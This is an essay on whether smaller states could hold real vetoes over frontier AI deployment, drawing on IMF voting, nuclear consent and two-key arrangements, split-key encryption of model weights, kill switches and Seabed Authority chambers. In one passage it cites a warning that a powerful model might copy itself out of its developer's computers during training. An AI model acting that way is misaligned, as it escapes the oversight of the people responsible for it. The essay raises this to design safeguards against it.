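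These objections give little reason to think the formal vote restrains the strongest member. Copelovitch attributes more influence to other rich countries and Nelson attributes more to the staff, but on both accounts most of the bargaining happens before directors would vote. Stone's theory is more encouraging for small members on routine business, which the formal rules do govern. In an AI agency, that might include testing standards, budgets and inspection schedules. Releasing a model that could give the United States a lasting lead over China would not be routine, and Stone's theory predicts that a vote against it would fail.

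### When smaller members changed the outcome

The best evidence that votes can restrain powerful members comes from a meeting in Madrid in October 1994. The large industrial countries wanted to create SDR 16 billion of new reserves, mainly for countries that had joined too recently to have received any. Developing countries wanted a larger amount for everybody. Creating SDRs requires 85% of the votes, so the developing countries could block the plan together, and they did. In 1997 the members agreed on SDR 21.4 billion instead.

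The developing countries had therefore used their votes to block a proposal that the United States supported, and they got a larger one. But the larger proposal required a treaty amendment, which needed American acceptance, and it did not take effect until 2009.

African countries won concessions in 2006 with far fewer votes. The Executive Board was preparing quota increases for China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey. Three directors representing African countries threatened to oppose the package, according to GlobalCapital's *Fund pressured to tilt reform to the poor*. The Board then added promises to write a new quota formula within about a year, keep developing countries' quotas from eroding further, and make no more one-off increases before the main reform. In 2008, members agreed on a new formula and nearly tripled basic votes.

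The three directors had well under the 15% of votes needed to block the package, so their threat can't have worked through voting power alone. A reform meant to make the IMF more representative would have looked bad if Africa had voted against it. A small state on an AI board might have similar influence over a decision the leaders wanted to present as benefiting all humanity, but less over one they were willing to defend as a matter of national security.

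The IMF has also made at least one large loan that the United States didn't want. In 1981 the Reagan administration objected to lending India SDR 5 billion, then the largest loan in the IMF's history. The American director abstained, and the Executive Board approved the loan. The other members could therefore go ahead without American support, at least when the United States chose not to fight.

### What would count as a binding vote

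Showing that votes bind a leading state would require a case in which it badly wanted to do something, could have done it alone, lost the vote and obeyed anyway. The IMF cases all lack at least one of these conditions. The United States could not create SDRs by itself in 1994, and it doesn't seem to have cared enough about India's loan in 1981. When it has wanted to help a country more than the IMF would, it has been able to use its own money. It offered Mexico up to $20 billion in 1995 alongside the IMF's loan, and gave Argentina a $20 billion currency swap line in 2025.

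The equivalent for AI would be a board voting to stop an American company from releasing a finished model that the US government wanted released. The model would have to stay off the market for months while a Chinese rival gained ground, and inspectors would have to confirm that the company wasn't using it internally either. If the United States complied because its suppliers had threatened to stop shipping chips, that would be stronger evidence that the threat worked than that the vote did.

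Before then, governments could learn from smaller tests by recording what a frontier state wanted before each vote, how much it would lose if defeated, and what it did afterwards. If it accepted minor defeats but found a way around every major one, Stone would be right about AI too. If it also accepted some major defeats, without any threat from its suppliers, other states would have a reason to trust the vote that they can't find in the IMF's record.

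## Whether a veto over deployment can be made to hold

The United States accepts some limits at the IMF because it still wants the other members' money and cooperation. Advanced AI could remove that reason. Forethought suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Whoever ran the project might hand power back afterwards, but nobody could make them. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it would require very fast progress concentrated in one place. If it happened, Canada or the Netherlands could not enforce a vote against deploying the next model.

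A veto over deployment therefore has to survive a large shift in power towards the state it restrains. The closest historical cases are the vetoes that Britain and other American allies held or wanted over nuclear weapons.

### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in August 1943 to pool their atomic research. Under the US and UK governments' *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb "against third parties without each other's consent". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would set the programme of work and settle disputes over the agreement. Canada had a seat on the committee but no right of consent. In return for its own right of consent, Britain let the American president decide what post-war commercial benefits it could fairly have.

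The United States asked for Britain's consent before using the atomic bomb. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test, Field Marshal Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed to the bomb's use against Japan, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). American officials evidently took the consent clause seriously enough to get an answer on record. But because Britain agreed, nobody knows how those officials would have responded to a refusal.

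Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). That November, Robert Lovett of the State Department told two senators that the US government meant to scrap the consent clause and move most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium to North America. He explained that Britain had wanted the clause partly because an American atomic attack in Europe could provoke reprisals against British cities. Defence Secretary Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that one of the senators, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed.

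The British negotiators arrived with Cabinet orders not to ship any uranium. By January 1948 they had given up the clause and agreed to run down most of the stockpile, and the United States was to get the Belgian Congo's entire output for two years. In his *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948), Lovett assured Congress that "all embarrassing political provisions" were gone. The new arrangement was informal, so it needed no Senate vote. According to the National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952), it declared the earlier atomic agreements "null and of no effect", with a few exceptions, none of them about using the bomb.

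The veto lasted less than five years. By then the United States could build bombs without British scientists, Britain badly needed American money, and the legislators who found out about the clause had never approved it. Uranium was Britain's best remaining leverage, and Britain traded much of it away in the same deal.

Britain tried again in December 1950, when it feared that the United States might use atomic bombs in China. President Truman told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not consider using them without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down wouldn't make it better. The next day's joint statement mentioned only Truman's "desire" to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British took it out of the copy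 they sent to Washington but kept it in their own, according to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) and the notes attached to it.

### Two keys for one missile

Britain regained a right to refuse, but only over weapons on its own soil. In January 1952 the two governments announced that any emergency use of American bases in Britain would be "a matter for joint decision". The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) set out the procedure. The two leaders would speak personally. American bombers could take off on warning of an attack, but could not pass a set line without further orders.

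This right covered only American forces in Britain, and the United States could move its aircraft elsewhere whenever it liked. The arrangement still proved much more durable than the wartime clause, because Britain owned the land and the United States wanted to go on using it. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) finds that successive prime ministers and presidents updated and reaffirmed the arrangement.

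The 60 Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain from 1958 also came with a physical veto. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain owned and operated the missiles, the United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads, and the two governments had to decide jointly to launch. Sandys, the defence minister, told Parliament that a launch would need a "joint positive decision" (Hansard, *Guided Missiles Anglo-US Agreement*). Each launch required a British officer's key to start the launch sequence and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

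The British and American vetoes were not equally strong. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, consider it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. They think it was perhaps not impossible for a British crew to arm a missile without the American. A former launch officer recalled that working out ways around the two keys was "a game we all played". In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the problem in every missile.

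The need for speed also weakened the American veto. Planners first intended to store the warheads separately, so a missile would take between 24 and 57 hours to prepare, but British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A decision in May 1960 to keep the warheads on the missiles cut the preparation time to 15 minutes. The US secretary of state was warned that the United States' only real control would then be one of the firing keys. A company that wants its model to answer customers immediately would press for similar shortcuts.

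Britain retired the Thor missiles in 1963 because they were expensive and unsuited to striking back after an attack. Nobody had overridden the British key, but it had covered only 60 missiles, and the United States had many others. A veto over one AI model would similarly lose its value once the developer had a better model that the veto didn't cover.

A congressional committee thought that American custody of weapons in allied hands elsewhere in Europe had become "fictional", according to a document published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Another document from the archive shows that the committee supported electronic locks that would stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code, but warned against fitting them to every weapon before there was operational experience with them. These locks strengthened the veto of the United States, which had designed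 them. Allies who relied on a lock inside an Nvidia chip would also be relying on an American lock.

### The fleet NATO never built

In the early 1960s the United States offered its allies a share in a new nuclear force. The US State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council* describes sea-based missiles that members would jointly own, pay for, control and crew. When Time published *NATO Facts Without Flowers*, the plan for this Multilateral Force called for 20 surface ships with multinational crews, and the United States would keep its veto at first.

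The governments could not agree on who could fire the missiles or forbid their use. Livingston Merchant, the American envoy for the project, advised President Kennedy that the United States did not yet need to give up its veto and could insist on unanimity, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A memo published by the National Security Archive suggested a lower threshold for matters such as production, deployment and targeting, but unanimity for firing, which would have let any member block a launch.

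In talks with the Americans, Britain's Denis Healey expected the United States and Britain to have one veto each and the non-nuclear members to share a third. Germany might get a fourth. Healey also asked whether the vetoes should be physical as well as legal, and how to recover the force if NATO collapsed, according to notes published by the National Security Archive. The members of a joint AI project would also have to work out how to recover the model if the project collapsed, since each could leave with a copy.

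In June 1964 the British defence secretary told Parliament that there was still no decision on firing and that Britain assumed an American veto (Hansard, 1964). The members never built the fleet. Even if they had, their vetoes would not have covered the rest of the American arsenal.

NATO settled for consultation when it founded the Nuclear Planning Group, which it calls a consultative process, in December 1966. Defence ministers from Canada, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States attended the first meeting in April 1967. Robert McNamara, the American minister, led a discussion of strategic forces and missile defence, and the group concluded that the existing strategic forces were adequate (NATO 1967). The group still gives allies information and a regular hearing. It does not limit the United States' freedom to act, which is probably a large part of why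 it has lasted.

American allies thus kept a veto over weapons that stood on their territory or that their own people had to help fire, but lost it or never got it over weapons under American control.

### Off-switches and scattered data centres

MacAskill's design for a joint AGI project is meant to give the eight allied founders something like the British key. In Forethought's description, half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The main purpose is to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

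The draft treaty that accompanies the design specifies where the computers would be but leaves out the kill switches and the encryption. It is also unclear whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, New Zealand could shut down the project by itself. If the switch needed six founders, the United States and any three allies could keep a dangerous model running.

An off switch works only if somebody uses it and the signal arrives, so a host government could keep the model running by cutting the cable. If the chips instead needed a new key from the founders every week, cutting the cable would stop the model within a week. The weekly key is a physical version of the approval requirement in the five-state example.

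### Six keys out of nine

One way to share a model is to encrypt the whole file with a single key, which is a very large number, and then split the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key in 1979. Cutting the file itself into nine pieces would be simpler but worse, because losing one piece would ruin the model.

A secret number, say 7, can be split among three people so that any two of them can recover it. The line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7. Each person gets one point on the line, with heights of 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

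For nine founders, the line becomes a curve whose equation includes powers of x up to x<sup>5</sup>. Determining such a curve takes six points. Each founder gets one point, so any six can together recover the key. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, so that five points reveal nothing about the key.

Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine states, 28 exclude the United States and could unlock the model without it. Washington would be unlikely to accept that. It could ask for the key to be split into two halves, both needed to unlock the model. The United States would hold one half, and the eight allies would share the other so that any five of them could rebuild it.

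| | Any six of the nine founders | The United States and any five of the eight allies |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest groups that can unlock the model | 84 | 56 |
| Who can refuse | Any four founders | The United States alone, or any four allies |
| Can the allies unlock it without the United States? | Yes, if six agree | No |
| Lost shares that lock the model for good | Any four | The American share, or any four allied shares |

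Both versions would stop the United States from opening a locked model without shares from five allies. They would also protect the model from thieves, who would need at least six of the nine shares. The Five Eyes countries would hold five, one too few to open the model. Countries outside the founding group, such as France, Brazil and Kenya, would have no share and so no physical veto.

### Ways around the key

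The key protects the model only once the weights are encrypted. During training, the weights are in the computers' memory in usable form unless the chips keep them encrypted. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. Somebody could copy it before the founders received their shares, and the founders might not find out. A powerful model might also copy itself out of the company's computers before training finished, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The founders would therefore need their own people on site from the first day of training.

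Running the model creates the same problem, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. If the founders unlocked the model once and left it unlocked, they would lose their veto. Renewing the unlock every week would preserve the veto, as long as the chips erased the key on time and never let the decrypted weights out.

Even a split key that worked perfectly couldn't stop a government from training another model. Suppose the first model took three months to train on all of the project's computers. If the United States seized the half of those computers on its own territory and kept the code, the data and most of the researchers, it could repeat the run in about six months, or sooner with chips from private companies. It could also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers while the old one was still running. The split key would give the allies a few months to bargain,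 threaten or catch up.

The design of the key determines how much the allies could do in those months. If any six founders can unlock the model, the allies could keep using it in their own data centres after the United States left. Washington would prefer a key that requires the American share, but the allies would then lose access to the model when they needed it most.

Seizing a site also gives the host government time. American soldiers could disconnect the kill switches at a data centre in Texas, and engineers could then spend months trying to extract the weights from the chips. The British veto over Thor was strong because the crews were British and the missiles were in Britain, but at the Texas site the Americans would have that advantage. The allies would be safer if the project kept its most capable model only in data centres outside the United States, but the Americans might well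 refuse because an ally could then seize it.

Much depends on how well the hardware would withstand such an attack, which the people who propose these controls treat as an open question. MacAskill wants split weights only "if technically feasible". Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a project run by the US government alone, recommends a special programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements, which would explore controls built into AI chips. Before a government gives up anything for a share of a key, it could ask for a trial in which engineers from a frontier state have several months to try to open a locked machine.

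### Pooled chips and a minority's right to stop them

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence aims to prevent secret retraining by leaving no country enough chips to do it. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing into a few supervised sites, and research above a certain amount of computation could happen only there. Member states would use the resulting models for approved purposes, and the organisation would monitor their use. At first it would have a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries pooled those industries in the 1950s.

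The members could stop this organisation as well as one another. Perhaps 30% of them could trigger remote off-switches on the computers. The threshold is low so that a group of states can't protect a dangerous project by refusing to act. The organisation could also cut off a state that broke the rules, first from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing power, with each step requiring a larger majority. As a last resort, a state could destroy a data centre with missiles, so the organisation would build the sites far from towns.

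The collective switch would give small states more power than any arrangement in the nuclear cases, since three of its nine members could stop everyone's frontier AI. The missiles would not give them that much power, because few governments have weapons that can reach a data centre on another continent or could survive retaliation.

The main difficulty is establishing the veto, because the United States and China would have to hand over the chips that make them powerful. The proposal calls for France, Britain and other willing states to declare in advance that building AGI outside a cooperative framework threatens them. If that failed, they could escalate from market restrictions to cyberattacks, sabotage and finally missile strikes. The proposal argues that a strike need not lead to nuclear war, because Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without causing one. But Ukraine was already defending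 itself against an invasion, whereas a French missile strike on Virginia would start a war between nuclear-armed allies. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

Hidden chips would remain a problem even if the leaders joined. The author estimates that better methods increase what a fixed set of chips can achieve about tenfold each year. At that rate, a government that hid 1% of the pool could, after two years, do what the whole pool can do today. The pool would also be more capable by then, and the organisation could tighten its limits as methods improved. But if the whole pool were enough to design a dangerous pathogen today, the hidden 1% would be enough in two years, however far ahead the pool was.

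### How many governments should hold the switch

Spies could steal an off-switch from any government that holds one, and the government itself could use it in an unrelated dispute. With nine governments, there would be nine sets of officials, offices and networks to protect. Forethought lists weaker information security as one drawback of involving more countries. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that keeping model weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help.

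The number of founders needed to use the switch matters a great deal. Suppose each of nine founders has a 2% chance in any year of misusing its switch or having it stolen and used, and an even chance of agreeing to shut the model down in a real emergency. If the founders act independently, the chances are as follows.

| Founders needed to shut the model down | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown in a real emergency |
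|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 75% |
| 6 | Close to zero | 25% |

Requiring two or three founders to agree to a shutdown removes nearly all of the risk of misuse and keeps most of the protection. Requiring six would make the off-switch fail in three out of four emergencies, though six may be sensible for unlocking a model. The founders should therefore require more of their members to agree to start a model than to stop it.

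Real governments would not act so independently. Washington could press several allies at once to leave a model running. A flaw shared by all nine switches could also let a thief use every one of them, much as one faulty design affected every Thor missile. The founders could reduce that risk by buying switches from different makers.

Whether a shutdown can be reversed also matters. If a thief paused the model, the founders could restart it once they had checked what happened. The multi-sovereign proposal also suggests building in a way to destroy large computing clusters, and a thief who could use that might do damage that took years to repair. Destruction should need many more votes than a pause, if the founders allow it at all. Even a pause would do harm once hospitals and power grids relied on the model. A government could therefore threaten one to win a trade dispute, and others might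 hesitate to order one when they should.

Veto holders also have to hear about an emergency in time. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an alert system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year it had cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But that system served one government. A joint AI project would need inspectors at every site who could warn all nine capitals directly, without asking the host government's permission.

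## Which states would get votes, and whether the leaders would join

None of the nine governments that would hold an off-switch in MacAskill's design is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Other detailed plans also favor some states over others. The "bridge powers" partnership is for countries that already have substantial talent and computing power, and Scher and colleagues suggest extra council seats for states with leverage over AI development. A plan can therefore give a good deal of power to some non-frontier states, such as the Netherlands, without giving any more to others, such as Kenya.

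In a note for Forethought, MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control of AGI.

### What poor and populous countries would hold

Countries in good standing would share the 10 equity points that MacAskill reserves for them, with five split equally and five by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, each would get about 0.026 points from the equal split. A country with 1% of the world's people would get another 0.05 for its population.

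| Country | People | Points from the equal half | Points from the population half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| China | 1.42 billion | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Nigeria | 240 million | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Brazil | 213 million | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Kenya | 58 million | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| El Salvador | 6 million | 0.03 | Less than 0.01 | 0.03 |

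Africa's 54 countries, with about 1.5 billion people, would together hold about 2.3 points. New Zealand, with about 5 million people, would hold 1.9 points if the eight allied founders had equal shares.

A seat on the project's board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment. India would fall just short, even if the equity it received free counted as investment. For a $1 trillion training run, 1% would cost $10 billion. India could afford that, but it is nearly a third of what Kenya's government spends in a year. Even New Zealand, a founder, would not get a seat if the allies' shares were proportional to the size of their economies.

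Countries in good standing would get other benefits that may matter more to them than a fraction of a vote. Forethought lists cheap but restricted access to the project's models, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. But the project's voters would decide who is in good standing, so Kenya could lose all of these benefits in a vote where it held 0.06 points out of 100.

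### Four bases for dividing votes

MacAskill bases his reserved points on two ideas of fairness (equality between states and equality between people) and the rest of his equity on a third, contribution. The table shows the approximate share of votes that six countries would each have if a world body allocated votes by only one of these ideas, with economic output as a proxy for contribution.

| Country | One state, one vote | Population | Economic output |
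|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 26% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 17% |
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 3.5% |
| Netherlands | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Kenya | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| El Salvador | 0.5% | 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |

Developing countries would not all want the same rule. India's share of the vote would be about 35 times as large under population voting as under state equality, while El Salvador would lose most of its share. Kenya would do slightly better under population voting. China would do equally well under population and output, so it could accept population voting with little loss. The United States would lose much more, because its share would fall from 26% under output to 4% under population.

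The fourth basis is exposure to harm. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) object that a small group of people in rich countries makes choices that could put everyone at risk. They want these choices made through processes that represent the interests of everyone affected. Under the protocol they sketch, no state could allow an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety unless the international community authorised it. This is an approval requirement like the one in the five-state example.

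Exposure to harm from AI is a good reason to include a country but a poor way to set its share of the votes. If the danger is human extinction, everyone is equally exposed and votes should be proportional to population. If the danger is job losses, the Philippines could ask for extra votes because more than a million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. A country with badly defended banks could ask for more because of cyberattacks. Each government would emphasise the harm that gave it the most votes, and there is no agreed way to add the harms together.

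### What developing countries have asked for

Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have mostly asked for access, money and a larger role for the UN. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in the global South, where computing power, talent and data are scarcest. India made access a main theme of the summit it hosted a year later. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali backed a declaration calling for a $60 billion African AI fund.

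In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia, called for AI governance centred on the UN, with help for developing countries to build their own capacity. The host, Brazil's President Lula, warned against letting AI become the privilege of a few countries. WAICO promised training and access to many of the governments that signed its agreement in 2026.

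States left out of AI governance have a real grievance. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries take no part in existing international AI governance initiatives. They also warn that small states may end up negotiating with companies as well as governments, because the companies' technical advantages give them political influence. They suggest explicit targets for balanced participation in the UN's Global Dialogue.

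None of these demands would give a government a veto over an American training run. Governments may have concluded they couldn't get one, or they may worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. If they worry more about missing out, giving developing countries votes would not necessarily slow frontier AI. A government that wants cheap access to the next model might vote against pausing it, particularly if the developer had promised to build a data centre in its capital.

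### How chambers work at the Seabed Authority

Chamber voting lets founders avoid choosing a single basis for votes, because states with different interests can each have a chamber of their own.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, has an unusually elaborate system for allocating seats. Its Assembly includes every member, but its 36-seat Council makes most of the important decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) divides the Council seats among five groups.

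| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Voting chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2% of world consumption or net imports of the relevant minerals | Its own |
| Investors | 4 | States from among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining | Its own |
| Exporters | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals from mines at home, including at least two developing states | Its own |
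| Special interests | 6 | Developing states, such as populous, landlocked, island and least developed ones | The developing states' chamber |
| Regions | 18 | States chosen to balance the Council geographically | The developing states' chamber for those that are developing; none for the others |

The Council tries for consensus first. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber votes against it. If all 36 members vote, 24 must be in favour. Oxman (1994) notes in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* that any three states in one of the four-member chambers can therefore block a decision. Two votes against are not enough, because a tie is not a majority.

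Decisions on the most sensitive subjects, including mining rules, treaty amendments and revenue distribution, always need consensus, so any one Council member can block them.

Applications to explore or mine follow a very different rule. Once the Authority's technical commission has recommended a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan passes automatically. Two industrial states in a four-member chamber can prevent a rejection, because a 2–2 tie denies the opponents their majority, although Oxman puts the number at three. Two investor states could therefore save a mining plan that the other 34 members wanted to stop.

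A mining company needs the Authority's approval, but its opponents can block approval only by winning over every chamber. A frontier state could offer the same arrangement for AI, in which each release would go ahead after 60 days unless the council rejected it. Non-frontier states would then have an approval requirement that rarely stopped a release. Before they bargain over seats, they should examine the deadline and what happens when it passes.

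The Global Environment Facility, which mainly funds projects in developing countries, has a simpler way to balance donors and recipients. In a formal vote, a decision needs support from 60% of participating countries and from donors that provide 60% of contributions. Either a few large donors or a large number of poor countries can therefore block a decision.

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, helps developing countries stop making and using ozone-depleting chemicals. Its committee has seven developed and seven developing members. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, decisions need two thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. That means at least ten votes, including four from each group, so any four developed or any four developing members can block a project. Funds like this mostly decide how to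 spend money that donors have already promised. An AI council would have a harder job, because it would be trying to restrain what the leading states could do on their own.

### An AI council with three chambers

Suppose an AI council had fifteen seats, divided into three chambers. The United States and China would form the first chamber. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany, which supply the chip industry, would form the second. The rest of the world would elect the nine members of the third by region. A decision would need ten votes, and the chambers would have to accept it.

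The founders would need to define acceptance carefully. They could copy the Seabed Authority's ordinary rule, under which a decision passes unless a majority of any chamber opposes it, or they could require a majority of every chamber to vote in favour. The two rules give different results only when a chamber is tied, which happens in a two-member chamber whenever the members disagree.

| Members opposing a decision | Can they block it if each chamber must only avoid a majority against? | Can they block it if each chamber needs a majority in favour? |
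|---|---|---|
| The United States or China alone | No | Yes |
| The United States and China together | Yes | Yes |
| Two of the four chip suppliers | No | Yes |
| Three of the four chip suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| Five of the nine other members | Yes | Yes |
| Any six members from any chambers | Yes | Yes |

Under the looser rule, China and nine other members could order an American company to pause unless a majority of the suppliers' chamber opposed it. Washington would be very unlikely to accept that, and Beijing would have the same worry about orders to Chinese companies. Both would probably insist on the stricter rule, which gives each a veto over any order to pause.

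The same rule would help the other chambers if a developer needed the council's permission. Two chip suppliers could block an American company from releasing its model weights, and so could five members from the rest of the world. The founders could require permission for releasing weights, which nobody can undo, but have ordinary deployments approved automatically after a deadline.

Nine seats are very few for the other 187 or so states, each of which could expect a two-year term roughly once in forty years. The founders could instead admit every state to the third chamber and drop the requirement for ten votes overall. The United States would keep its veto in its own chamber however many states sat in the third. Kenya would have a permanent vote, which would be one among about 187, but it could combine that vote with those of other African governments.

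Taiwan's chip factories give it the best claim to a supplier's seat, but China would object to treating it as a state. Both belong to the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan as a customs territory. An AI council could use similar wording, although China might resist it more strongly in a body that dealt with security.

The chambers would also have to change as the industry changed. The Seabed Authority's Assembly draws up lists of qualifying countries before each Council election, and a state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. An AI council could do the same if, say, France reached the frontier. A third member of the first chamber could be outvoted there, so the council would then have to decide whether to give France its own veto.

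### Why the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority

Chambers are attractive partly because they might persuade leading states to join. Forethought's survey counts against this, since it suggests that the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority because the other members wouldn't agree to weighted votes. The record supports only part of that claim, which Forethought makes cautiously in one passage ("It sounds as though") and more firmly in others.

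Voting power was at first among the United States' objections to the Law of the Sea Convention. When President Reagan refused to sign it in 1982, his administration complained that an assembly with one vote per nation would set the International Seabed Authority's policy, and that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Council and too little influence there. It also objected to production limits and a requirement that mining companies share their technology.

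The 1994 agreement dealt with most of this without weighting votes. The Assembly has to work from the Council's recommendations on any subject both bodies handle. The chambers let industrial states block decisions together. The agreement also reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in November 1994. That state is the United States, which would keep its claim even if China's economy became larger.

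These concessions satisfied the American government. It signed the agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after the General Assembly adopted it, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate in October. President George W. Bush also urged the Senate to approve it.

The obstacle was the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Its Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty unanimously in 2004, and a majority of the committee backed it again in the 2007 report *Convention on the Law of the Sea*. The committee assured senators that any decision that imposed a substantive obligation on the United States, or affected the budget, would need American consent. The full Senate never voted on the treaty.

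Two committee members, Jim DeMint and David Vitter, dissented in 2007. They did complain about votes, writing that the United States would pay 22% of the costs but have "one vote in the 152 nation assembly, and no veto". But they gave more space to other objections:

- payments to the Authority from mining and offshore drilling, which they regarded as a tax
- lawsuits over pollution from land
- arbitrators whom the UN Secretary-General might choose
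- possible limits on military and intelligence activities

In 2012, 31 senators announced their opposition to the Law of the Sea Treaty in a letter, published by Vote Smart as *Letter to Harry Reid, Majority Leader of the United States Senate*. In the letter, they objected to the loss of sovereignty, the redistribution of wealth to poorer countries and compulsory settlement of disputes, but didn't mention how the Authority counts votes. Three more senators brought the total to 34, just enough to defeat the treaty in that Congress, according to Opinio Juris' *US Will Not Join the Law of the Sea Treaty* (2012).

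Critics were right that the United States would not have had a complete veto. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* points out that one negative vote can block a Council decision only where the Council must act by consensus. On other matters, the United States would need two allies in its chamber to block a decision. More voting power might have won over a few senators, but it would not have satisfied those who objected to foreign judges or to paying royalties.

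### What extra votes can buy

The 1994 changes brought in most other industrial states. In July of that year, nearly all of the 61 states that had ratified the Convention were developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). By October 2007, every NATO member except Turkey and the United States had joined, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that most of them had waited for the 1994 agreement. The new voting rules don't fully explain this, because the same agreement also scrapped the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology. But governments that had held back for years accepted the package as a whole.

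Developing countries made large concessions over the International Seabed Authority, but the United States still did not join. A draft resolution in the U.S. Senate (2025) argued that the country should join so that it could vote on seabed policy. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters without waiting for the Authority. The leading state in AI has an even better alternative to membership in an international body, because its companies already build frontier models on its own territory.

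Offering more votes can win over a government that fears being outvoted, but it helps much less with one that doesn't want to be bound by any international body. The US government currently seems to hold the latter position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. Offering the United States 60% of the votes instead of 52% would not address that objection.

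China might be easier to persuade on voting rules, though perhaps not on limits on its laboratories. It helped found WAICO on the principle of sovereign equality, and it can expect many of the other members to support it. But WAICO doesn't restrict Chinese laboratories, so China's membership isn't evidence that it would accept a vote to pause one of them. Each leader might also refuse to join because of the other. MacAskill leaves China out of his founding group because he assumes the United States wouldn't accept it.

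Non-frontier states should therefore avoid making concessions before the leaders join. They could offer the leaders a chamber with a veto that would exist only once both the United States and China had ratified the treaty. If China could take up the chamber alone, it would control the frontier states' veto by itself, which might push Washington to join but would be a bad arrangement if Washington stayed out. Until both had joined, the other states could run the parts of the agreement that don't need the leaders, such as shared testing and common conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

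Before conceding anything to get the United States to sign, they could also ask how it would approve the agreement. A treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, but Congress authorised American membership of the IMF with an ordinary law, which takes a simple majority in each house. An ordinary law might also have been enough to join the Seabed Authority, which 34 senators opposed in 2012, enough to block a treaty.
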